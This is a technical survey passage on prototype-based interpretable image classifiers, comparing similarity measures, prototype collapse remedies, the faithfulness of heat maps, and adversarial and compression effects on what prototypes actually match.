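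Deformable ProtoPNet uses cosine similarity and divides each prototype into several parts, up to nine in a three-by-three grid. Each part can shift to fit the new image, so the prototype can match a bird in a different pose. The network was more accurate than ProtoPNet, but it was unclear which of the two changes caused the improvement.

Willard and colleagues tested the changes separately with a framework called ProtoPNeXt. For each version, they used 12 days of computation on a graphics processor to search for good training settings. With all six feature extractors they tried, the first settings tested with cosine similarity gave better accuracy than the best settings found with Euclidean distance. Movable parts brought no measurable improvement. With ResNet-50 on uncropped bird photographs, the network with cosine similarity and fixed prototypes reached 86.4 percent accuracy, and the deformable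 one reached 85.5 percent. The deformable version also had more settings to tune and took longer to reach its best accuracy, so the fixed limit on computation may have put it at a disadvantage.

In a second search, Willard and colleagues maximised the product of accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages three quantities: how few prototypes the network uses, how consistently each one responds to the same body part, and how little its activation changes when noise is added to the image. With ResNet-50, the score rose from 67.6 to 81.4, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The resulting network has 253 prototypes for 200 species.

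Part of such an improvement can come simply from using fewer prototypes. For prototypes that cover one grid cell, the sparsity measure equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. It is 0.1 with ten prototypes per class and 0.79 with 253 prototypes in total. This difference adds 23 points to the average of the three measures. A higher score does not necessarily mean that individual prototypes are easier to understand, and Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out other desirable qualities.

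In *HyperPG* (2026), Li, Rudolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity again, focusing on how much they depend on careful training. They used ProtoPNet's full training procedure and a simplified one with a single optimizer and a fixed learning rate. They also introduced HyperPG prototypes, which have a direction, a preferred cosine similarity to that direction, and a tolerance around that similarity. The table shows accuracy on the birds.

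| Training and feature extractor | Ordinary network | Euclidean | Cosine | HyperPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Full, DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| Simplified, ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Simplified, vision transformer | 78.5 | 23.4 | 69.2 | 72.9 |

With ResNet-50, Euclidean prototypes lost 12.5 points under simplified training, cosine prototypes lost 6.8 and HyperPG prototypes lost 3.5. These results agree with Willard and colleagues' finding that ProtoPNet's original similarity score needs a lot of tuning. The claim in *HyperPG* that cosine prototypes beat even the ordinary network holds only for DenseNet-121.

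HyperPG's flexibility can make a prototype harder to explain. If a prototype responds most strongly to a cosine similarity of 0.5, its best matches form a ring of vectors 60 degrees from its direction. Two vectors on opposite sides of the ring both match perfectly, even though they are 120 degrees apart and therefore less similar to each other than two perpendicular vectors.

### Prototype collapse

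A class's prototypes sometimes converge until they all represent the same feature, which makes all but one redundant. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020.

Neural collapse happens late in training. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by making the correct classes more probable. The feature vectors of each class contract toward their mean, and the class means move apart until every pair forms the same angle. This angle is 120 degrees for three classes, while for 200 classes its cosine is −1/199, so the means are almost perpendicular.

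Contraction helps classification but removes the differences that part-prototypes are supposed to represent. If every patch of every goldfinch had the same feature vector, no prototype could match the head better than the wing, and all the class's prototypes would move to that vector.

This argument assumes that all patches contract, including background patches. But ProtoPNet's cluster cost requires only one patch per image to lie near a prototype, so the best-matching patches may be mainly the ones that contract. That would still draw several prototypes to the same place.

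Earlier networks added a penalty for similar prototypes, but the classification loss can outweigh it. Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), a method by Jia and colleagues, instead makes it impossible for prototypes of the same class to coincide by requiring them to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The Stiefel manifold is the set of all such groups of vectors, and AMP adjusts the prototypes after each training step to keep them on it.

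The score of class c is

z_c = Σ_k σ_k × max (u_k · f)²

where u_k is a prototype, f is the feature vector of a patch, the maximum is over all patches, and σ_k is a learned weight that cannot be negative. Training pushes these weights toward zero and removes prototypes whose weight reaches it. AMP starts with ten prototypes per class. Most bird images ended up with three active ones, and most car images with four.

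Perpendicular prototypes can still be arbitrary. For a patch with f = (0.6, 0.8), two equally weighted prototypes along the axes contribute 0.36 and 0.64. If both prototypes turn by 45 degrees, they contribute 0.98 and 0.02. Both pairs add up to 1, so the class score for this patch is the same, but the explanation now attributes nearly all of it to one prototype. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties that encourage each prototype to respond in a small area and different prototypes to respond in different areas.

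In the AMP paper's tests with ResNet-50 on birds, the method reached 88.4 percent accuracy, compared with 86.6 for the best earlier prototype network. Without the requirement that prototypes be perpendicular, accuracy fell to 85.2, and the consistency with which prototypes responded to the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0. These results support the constraint but do not establish that neural collapse caused the redundancy. The method can also make interpretation harder because its formula squares the product, so a feature vector that points exactly opposite to a prototype counts as a perfect match unless the feature extractor rules out such vectors.

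### Several example patches and vision transformers

A single patch shows a colour, a shape, a texture and a body part, so a user may not be able to tell which matters. ProtoConcepts, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents a prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a point. As Willard and colleagues explain, every training patch inside the ball is an equally good picture of the prototype, so projection is unnecessary. If five patches show red throats against different backgrounds, a user can rule out the background more easily than with one patch. But Elhadri and colleagues point out that users still have to work out what the patches have in common.

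Other designers moved prototypes to vision transformers. These networks split an image into small squares, compute a feature vector called a token for each, and update every token with information from all the others. ProtoViT, a 2024 network also by Ma and colleagues, builds a prototype from several smaller vectors and matches each to a different token, so the prototype can adapt to the shape of a part. Sharing information between tokens can help with classification, but a token may then contain information from far outside its own square.

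Li and colleagues conclude from their table that Euclidean prototypes are not viable on transformers. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested transformers only with simplified training, which also lowered the accuracy of Euclidean prototypes on ResNet-50.

### Where accuracy and interpretability diverge

Designers usually tested their own networks under their own conditions. Schlinge and colleagues instead trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same feature extractor, ResNet-50, and compared them on 22 interpretability measures, 13 of them new. They used images of birds and cars, as well as two collections of animal photographs, NICO and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). They split NICO, which has ten kinds of animals, by colour so that the backgrounds differed between training and test images. On AwA2, which has 50 kinds, the task was to predict visible attributes such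 as stripes.

One measure, local size, counts the prototypes whose activation is more than a tenth of the highest activation in the image.

| Dataset | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | accuracy | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Birds | local size | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Cars | accuracy | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Cars | local size | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | accuracy | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
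| NICO | local size | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| AwA2 | accuracy | 43.9 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| AwA2 | local size | 184 | 88 | 70 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets and had the smallest local size on three. On NICO, however, it activated 71 prototypes, about 20 times as many as ProtoPool, and was 1.5 points more accurate. Its local size hardly varied between datasets, probably because each of the 49 grid cells has to assign its shares to some prototype. Local size does not account for the weights in the last layer, so some of the 71 prototypes may not affect any class score.

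The rankings also diverged on background overlap, the part of a prototype's highlighted area outside the bird. ProtoPNet had the lowest overlap and ProtoPool the highest, although PIP-Net was more accurate than ProtoPNet. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that sharing encourages background prototypes, because birds of different species often appear against the same sky or foliage. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity, but this evidently did not prevent background prototypes.

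PIP-Net did best on two other groups of measures. Its prototypes responded to more clearly separate places in an image, and their activations changed least when Schlinge and colleagues altered colours, added noise or blurred the image. The second result is partly due to PIP-Net's training, which uses similar alterations. All three networks scored low on a measure of whether each prototype consistently responds to the same body part, with PIP-Net slightly ahead.

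Removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes with the original pruning method lowered its accuracy on birds from 70.2 to 69.1 percent. Schlinge and colleagues infer that these prototypes played a significant role in classification. The evidence is weak, because accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs, and pruning slightly raised accuracy on NICO.

All three networks were less accurate than in their original papers. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool lost 5 to 10 points on birds and cars, and PIP-Net lost 8. Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's loss mainly to its grid, which they reduced from 28 by 28 cells to 7 by 7 to match the other networks. Using the same grid makes the comparison fairer than one between published figures, but PIP-Net's prototypes might be more precise at their intended resolution.

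## Does the highlighted image region produce the prototype activation?

ProtoPNet's heat map treats each cell of the 7-by-7 grid as if it described only its own 32-by-32-pixel square of the photograph, about 2 percent of the image. The cell's feature vector usually depends on a much larger area, so a box around a bird's throat may leave out pixels that helped produce the activation.

### How much of the image a grid cell depends on

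The receptive field of a grid cell is the set of pixels that can affect its feature vector. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring cells of the layer before it, so the receptive field widens with each layer. A layer with filters k cells wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in its input. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after the first 3 by 3 filter and 5 pixels wide after the second. Pooling layers merge each 2 by 2 block of cells into one, which doubles j, so every later filter adds more pixels.

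VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's original feature extractors, has 16 layers of 3 by 3 filters in five stages, each ending with a pooling layer.

| After stage | Distance between cells | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 | 16 | 124 |
| 5 | 32 | 268 |

The final receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel photograph, so the central cell can depend on every pixel. A corner cell's field extends beyond the edges, but the part inside the photograph measures 150 by 150 pixels, or 45 percent of the image. On average, the fields of the 49 cells cover about 70 percent of the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for VGG-19 and reports an average of 100 percent for most other feature extractors in earlier prototype networks.

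A cell's position in the grid doesn't guarantee that the corresponding part of the image produced its activation. Carmichael and colleagues note that a network could swap the rows and columns of its final grid. The activation would stay the same, because it is the maximum over all cells, but the heat map would highlight a different part of the bird. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove the point in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network whose filters copy the value of the cell diagonally up and to the left. If only the top left pixel of a 3 by 3 image is on, the bottom right cell of the 2 by 2 output becomes active. Enlarging that output highlights the bottom right of the image, which had no influence on the result.

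These arguments show that a heat map can be wrong, but not how wrong it is for a trained network. The receptive field contains every pixel that could affect the activation, though a small group near the centre may account for nearly all of it.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels produce the activation, deleting them should make it fall. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran this test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with three ways of choosing the pixels:

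- Upsampling is the networks' own method. ProtoTree's version keeps only the best-matching cell before enlarging the grid.
- Smoothgrads measures how strongly the activation responds to a small change in each pixel, averages this over ten noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the pixel's value.
- Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) traces the activation back through the layers of the feature extractor.

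They deleted the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1 percent of the image and recomputed the similarity score after each step, always at the cell that originally matched best. They stopped at 2 percent because networks can behave unpredictably on images very different from their training data. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 2 percent is about 1,000 pixels, close to the area of one grid cell. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained in test images, averaged over the steps. Lower values mean a method found more of the pixels that mattered to the score.

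| Network and images | Upsampling | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, birds | 74.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, birds | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 88.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 95.0 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 90.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |

Upsampling did worst in every row. The regions it highlighted for ProtoTree were almost unrelated to the score, since deleting those pixels from bird images left 95 percent of the score intact. The gaps between methods were smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped those photographs, so even a poorly placed region was likely to cover some of the bird.

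Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletion to 10 percent of the image, using PRP on the training images that supplied the prototypes. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the score fell by 80 percent before 2 percent of the pixels were deleted. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required deleting about 7 percent. They infer that prototypes in these last two networks respond to larger areas. ProtoTree's slower drop may be partly due to its similarity formula. When the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's score drops from 9.21 to 3.93, a loss of 57 percent, while ProtoTree's score, exp(−d²), drops by only 2 percent.

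A second experiment counted a highlighted region as a miss if less than 5 percent of its pixels lay on the bird. With upsampling, the regions missed the bird for 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of its matches in test images. With PRP, both figures were 0.5 percent. Someone who relied on the upsampled regions would conclude that ProtoTree often classifies birds by their background, which Xu-Darme and colleagues call a "false sense of bias". But the background may still influence the classification, because the 5 percent threshold is lenient and a region with 90 percent of its pixels on the background counts as being on the bird.

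With upsampling, 8.8 percent of ProtoPNet's matches in test images missed the bird when the network used ResNet-50, and 23.3 percent did when it used VGG-19. With PRP, the shares fell to 8.0 and 16.6 percent. Some matches still miss the bird with the better map, so some of ProtoPNet's prototypes do seem to match the background.

### Why a drop in activation can mislead

Deleting pixels leaves a blotch that would not occur in a photograph. This may lower the activation by disturbing the feature extractor, even if the deleted pixels had little to do with the match. Stopping at 2 percent limits this effect but does not remove it, and it prevents the test from assessing larger regions. Deleting the same number of random pixels would show how much any damage lowers the activation, but Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison has no such baseline.

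The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) removed the regions highlighted as evidence for several networks and measured how much of the evidence remained. For PDiscoFormer, a vision transformer that classifies images by parts it has learned to find, 66.0 percent remained after filling the region with the image's mean colour, 62.5 percent after filling it with noise, and 108.4 percent after blurring it. Blurring removes less information because it preserves colours and rough shapes, but it should not increase the evidence. None of the three fills matches how a natural photograph would look without that part.

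Deletion can also mislead when a prototype matches two cells almost equally well, because deleting one match barely changes the maximum even though the network used it. Xu-Darme and colleagues avoid this by measuring the score at the original cell, but that score can drop more than the activation that reaches the class scores.

### Altering pixels outside the box

The opposite test leaves the highlighted region intact and changes the rest of the image. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most strongly activated prototype in each bird photograph and drew a box around the top 10 percent of its heat map. They then used 40 small gradient steps to search for changes outside the box that would lower the activation as much as possible. If the activation depended only on the pixels in the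 box, these changes could not affect it.

The table gives results for four networks that use ResNet-34 as the feature extractor. TesNet is the 2021 network by Wang and colleagues. The box shift is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Activation lost | Box shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
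| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

All four networks depend on pixels outside the box, and changing those pixels can change the predicted species. But searching for the most damaging change shows what the outside pixels could do, which may differ from what they contributed in the original photograph. The loss of activation also depends on more than the receptive field. ProtoPNet's activation fell only 7.0 percent with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's narrower receptive field, but TesNet's fell even less with ResNet-34. They suspect the reason is TesNet's similarity measure, which projects patches onto the prototype instead of computing a distance.

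Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to depend less on the image outside the highlighted region. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with that area masked, and the loss penalizes differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. With both changes, ProtoPNet's activation fell by only 1.7 percent and its accuracy stayed at 76.5 percent, although the second pass made training about 40 percent longer. The random rectangles alone reduced the activation drop to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy to 78.6 percent. ProtoPool's activation drop improved much less, from 11.2 to 8.4 percent.

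This training does not shrink the receptive field. It also exposes the network to damaged images, so damage would affect it less even if it still used the area outside the box in ordinary photographs. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that the boxes are accurate than it appears.

### Better maps for an existing network

One remedy leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces the heat map. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced PRP for this purpose. It distributes a prototype's activation over the pixels in three steps:

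1. It assigns the whole activation to the best-matching grid cell.
2. It divides that amount among the entries of the cell's feature vector, giving more to those closest to the prototype. An entry with squared difference d receives a share proportional to 1/(d + ε). If the activation is 4 and there are two entries, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.03, they receive about 3 and 1.
3. It passes these amounts back layer by layer to the pixels, in proportion to how much each input raised the value of the next layer.

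The resulting map reflects the network's weights, which upsampling does not use. It can also highlight separate areas for one prototype, such as a sticker and some letters on the same traffic sign.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether the original heat maps would reveal a known flaw. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training images of a ProtoPNet for traffic signs. The network then recognised all stop signs with the square but only 6.5 percent of those without it. In the heat maps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to respond to the square. Removing these two lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6 percent, but retraining the last layer raised it to 88.8 percent. Accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2 percent, so the recovery must have come from information about the square in the other eight prototypes.

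In a second network, half of the stop signs in training had the square. The heat maps highlighted broad areas around it, while the PRP maps marked the square itself for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven of them. Gautam and colleagues also started with images of random pixels and restored the original pixels in order of relevance. Averaged over 50 images, the activation rose faster with the PRP order than with the heat map order. Unlike the deletion comparison above, this test included a random order as a baseline. Like deletion, though, it uses unnatural images, in this case a few real pixels on a random background. Schlinge and colleagues later chose PRP to display the prototypes in their comparison of networks, partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' results.

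Wolf and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a map faithful only if it satisfies a list of axioms. ProtoPNet's heat map violates them because pixels that don't influence the score can receive high values, pixels that do influence it can fall below the display threshold, and the values don't add up to the score. Relevance propagation does not meet the standard either. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such methods can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output.

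Their own method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added, over all orders in which the pixels could be added to a blank image. Suppose an image has two pixels, and its squared distance to a prototype is 10 with neither pixel, 6 with only the first, 8 with only the second, and 2 with both. The first pixel changes the distance by −4 if it is added first and by −6 if it is added second, so its value is −5. The second pixel's value is −3, and the two values sum to the total change of −8.

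ProtoPFaith uses an approximation because an exact calculation for 50,176 pixels is infeasible. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score, so it explains a slightly different classifier from the original.

Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on birds, dogs and chest X-rays with five feature extractors. They altered pixels in order of their assigned importance and measured the change in the output. ProtoPFaith scored more than 1,000 times higher than the original heat map in every experiment. A ratio this large can arise when the lower score is close to zero, so it does not mean the new map is a thousand times more accurate. Shapley values are also computed by replacing pixels with a baseline value, which gives them an advantage in a test that alters pixels. They also share the problem of unnatural images.

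PRP and Shapley values estimate which pixels mattered most. Carmichael and colleagues object to any attempt to divide credit within a receptive field, which they consider unverifiable. Their corrected map marks the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell, which contains every pixel that could have affected the activation. This region is computed from the network's architecture and needs no estimate, but for most existing networks it is the whole photograph.

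### Networks restricted to the region they display

The other remedy changes the network so that pixels outside the displayed region cannot affect the score. PixPNet limits the filters and layers of the feature extractor to keep receptive fields small. A box around the receptive field is then exact and small enough to show part of an object. Carmichael and colleagues report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks. They also monitored training on separate validation images, whereas ProtoPNet and its successors had used the test images, which can inflate published accuracy.

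PixPNet's approach does not carry over directly to vision transformers, because their patches exchange information. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much existing transformer classifiers rely on this exchange. They took each region that an explanation highlighted and ran it through the network by itself, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction. The table shows accuracy on the bird images.

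| Network | Original | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The middle column exaggerates the dependence because the networks had never processed a region on its own. The last column is fairer because the networks were retrained, and ProtoPNet still loses almost 29 points there. Retraining can also have other effects. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6 percent in its original form to 84.7 percent after retraining, even though it had less information.

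Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, represents an image as a graph of isolated parts. It learns to divide the object into up to six parts without part labels, and it runs the patches of each part through the transformer separately. Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a certain head with a certain wing, so the last layers also process each of the up to 15 pairs jointly. This produces a separate vector for each pair and leaves the vectors of the individual parts unchanged.

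Every class has a prototype for each part and each pair. The score of class c is

z_c = Σ_k s × w_k × (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′ / E) × (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

where f_k is the vector of part k, w_k the share of the object that the part covers, and P_ck its prototype. In the second sum, f_uv and Q_c,uv are the vector and the prototype of the pair of parts u and v, and E is the number of pairs. The scales s and s′ are learned. A perfect match contributes zero and anything less subtracts from the score. If s is 10 and a head covers 0.3 of the bird, a cosine of 0.9 with the goldfinch prototype contributes −0.3 and a cosine of 0.6 with the sparrow prototype contributes −1.2. The head therefore favours the goldfinch by 0.9. All such differences add up exactly to the gap between the two class scores, and no separate map has to estimate them.

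Tomczyk and colleagues measured the cost by comparing IsoPartFormer with a version that lets all patches exchange information.

| Images and transformer | Full exchange | Isolated parts | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, smaller | 92.2 | 90.7 | 1.5 |
| Birds, larger | 92.6 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft, smaller | 93.5 | 90.3 | 3.2 |
| Aircraft, larger | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3.1 |
| Cars, smaller | 94.7 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
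| Cars, larger | 95.0 | 93.3 | 1.7 |

This comparison is more informative than one with ProtoPNet or ProtoViT, which used a much smaller transformer in these tests.

They also tested the isolation without blanking anything out, by replacing a part with the same part from an image of another class. On the fine-grained datasets, the new part's contribution pointed to the class it came from in 57 to 80 percent of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5 percent. The contributions of the other parts hardly changed.

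The guarantee covers each part's features but not its outline. IsoPartFormer assigns patches to parts using features computed from across the image, so pixels elsewhere can still affect where a part ends and how much weight it gets. The exact sum also gives contributions only for whole parts. If the head contributes 0.9, the formula does not show whether the beak, the eye or the colour of the crown was responsible.

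## Does closeness to a prototype mean what a person sees in it?

Even a box that marks exactly the right pixels does not show which property of those pixels matched the prototype, so closeness in latent space may still differ from the similarity a person sees.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues propose a testable condition in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*. They argue that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense to a person only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when the person finds them similar. Pointing out a similarity gives the person a reason only if the network's measure of similarity rests on the same grounds as theirs. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the feature vectors.

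The condition is too strict if taken literally, since people also disagree about what looks alike. But it separates two ways the network can fail, by matching patches that look different to a person or by not matching patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues designed one experiment for each.

### Noise that moves a match

The first experiment started with a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place in it, such as a head prototype that matched the head. Hoffmann and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would raise the similarity to the prototype at another place, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. They took 40 gradient steps and let each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

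The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, and the network still predicts the correct species. But the head prototype now matches the stomach, with a higher score than it originally had for the head.

To measure how often this works, they attacked the five most activated prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five moved to an arbitrary new place in 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 as the feature extractor and in 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. The rates would be lower if all five prototypes had to move.

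Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had already found a similar weakness in the autoencoder network that Li, Liu and colleagues built for handwritten digits. In one example, an image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is almost ten times the limit in the bird experiment if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

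Noise of this kind does not arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the result is not very surprising, because similar noise is known to change the predictions of ordinary classifiers. But the two attacks also show that an explanation can become absurd while the prediction stays correct, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the problem.

### Compression artefacts

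The second experiment uses JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A similar flaw could easily occur in practice when a dataset combines images from two sources.

They then ran the trained networks on test photographs from the compressed species, with and without compression. The two versions look nearly the same, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression. Scores dropped more for some prototypes than for others, so the prototypes that mattered most often differed between the two versions.

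The table shows percent accuracy on the full test set. "Matched" means the test images of the 100 chosen species have the same compression as in the original experiment. The last two columns are for networks trained with a remedy that compresses each training image with probability one half, whatever its species.

| Feature extractor | Original training, matched | Original training, clean | Remedy, matched | Remedy, clean |
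|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Only about half the images differ between the matched and clean test sets, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces to tell the two groups of species apart. A user could not discover this from the explanation, which would still show two bird patches side by side, and would look for the similarity in the feathers.

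With this remedy, accuracy no longer collapses on clean images and the scores of the top prototypes become much less erratic, though Hoffmann and colleagues report that some of the problem remains. They say their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but the loss from this one was small, at most 1.9 points on clean images compared with networks that had never trained on compressed images. However, a developer has to suspect compression before adding it to the training.

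Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images than about birds, because most people can tell a bird's stomach from its head but are much less able to judge whether two patches of a scan show the same thing.

### Which property a prototype responds to

Instead of asking whether the network and the user agree, a developer can try to find out what a particular prototype responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this by altering one property of an image at a time:

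- For hue, they shifted the colours.
- For saturation, they blended the image with a grey version of itself.
- For contrast, they blended it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bent the image along a wave in both directions.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail.

The importance of a property in one image is the original similarity score minus the score after the change, measured at the same patch. A prototype's general importance score for that property is the average of these differences over all training images, weighted by each image's original similarity score. The weighting matters because the similarity score for a beak prototype will hardly change, whatever is altered, in an image without such a beak. Suppose a hue change lowers the score by 2 in an image that originally scored 6, and by 0.1 in an image that scored 1. The weighted average is (2 × 6 + 0.1 × 1) / 7, or 1.73,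 whereas the plain average is 1.05.

Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet trained on birds. One prototype shows a pair of webbed feet. Changing the hue had a large effect on its score and changing the shape had little, although most people would probably take the webbed feet as the sign of a swimming bird. The best matches among photographs of other species also suggest that color matters more, because they show red feet. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, yet hue had no great effect on its score. It also matched birds with black eyes, and the matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

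Prototypes that look alike can also respond to different properties. For one photograph of a white pelican, four of the species' prototypes seemed to show much the same thing, but one matched mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each change so that all five moved the feature vectors by the same average amount. This makes the properties comparable, but it also hides whether the network is more sensitive to some of them overall. If the network were unusually sensitive to hue, the procedure would use a weaker hue change. The scores can therefore show that one prototype depends on hue more than another does, but not that the network as a whole relies on hue more than on shape. Nauta and colleagues also acknowledge that the changes overlap, since smoothing the texture can blur a shape.

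Their statistical check is hard to interpret. They compared the general scores from the training and test images and reported that p-values close to zero confirmed the two do not differ, but such values would normally indicate a difference. The evidence for the webbed-feet example is better, because anyone can look at the matching photographs.

### Consistency and stability

Nauta and colleagues' method still needs a person to look at each prototype's scores. Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced two summary scores for a whole network. The consistency score measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different images. The stability score measures how well the explanation withstands noise in the image. Both need images with annotated parts, so researchers can compute them for the bird photographs but not for Stanford Cars.

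A high consistency score shows that a prototype marks the same body part across photographs, but not what it responds to there. The prototype that responds to red feet could mark the feet in every photograph of its species and get a perfect score, yet a user who reads it as "webbed feet" would be wrong. The score can also be too low for a prototype with a clear meaning. A prototype that responds to red wherever it occurs would count as inconsistent if the red is on the throat of one bird and the crown of another.

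Stability has a similar limit, because the test uses random noise. A network may withstand random noise and still fail under noise designed to move a match.

Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PINet*, tried to make prototypes more stable without training on noisy images. Their network processes each training photograph together with an empty image. A mask taken from the first layer marks where the photograph produced a response, and the network keeps only those places when it processes the empty image. This produces rough features that resemble those of a noisy photograph. The network learns a second set of prototypes from these features, and the loss penalizes differences between the two sets.

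The table shows their results on birds with ResNet-34. The noisy images contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. EvalProtoPNet is the network that Huang and colleagues proposed along with the scores.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Consistency, clean | Consistency, noisy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 69.4 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 53.8 |
| ProtoPool | 80.3 | 72.6 | 32.4 | 12.5 | 57.6 |
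| TesNet | 82.8 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 30.1 | 65.4 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 84.0 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 36.2 | 72.1 |
| PINet | 85.1 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 76.1 |

On clean images, PINet is barely more consistent than EvalProtoPNet, but under noise its consistency is 16 points higher. Its accuracy on noisy bird images was also 3.0 to 6.5 points above the best competitor's with all six feature extractors that Shin and colleagues tested. Without the mask, accuracy with ResNet-34 fell from 85.1 to 53.6 percent.

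Even so, PINet's consistency drops by almost 19 points under noise, so many of its prototypes still change meaning in noisy images. The benefit is also smaller in vision transformers, where the better of two versions had a consistency of 46.8 on clean images and 41.2 on noisy ones. Shin and colleagues did not test noise designed to move a match.

### A picture of one class and a vote for another

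A prototype can also mislead when its picture is perfectly clear, if it supports a different class from the one it depicts. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) describe such a case in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*.

They trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from all other digits. Like the early digit network, it used whole-image prototypes with a decoder. It had several layers of prototypes. They then copied the four prototypes of the deepest layer into a simpler network with a single prototype layer, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of the network. This network classified 99.83 percent of the test images correctly.

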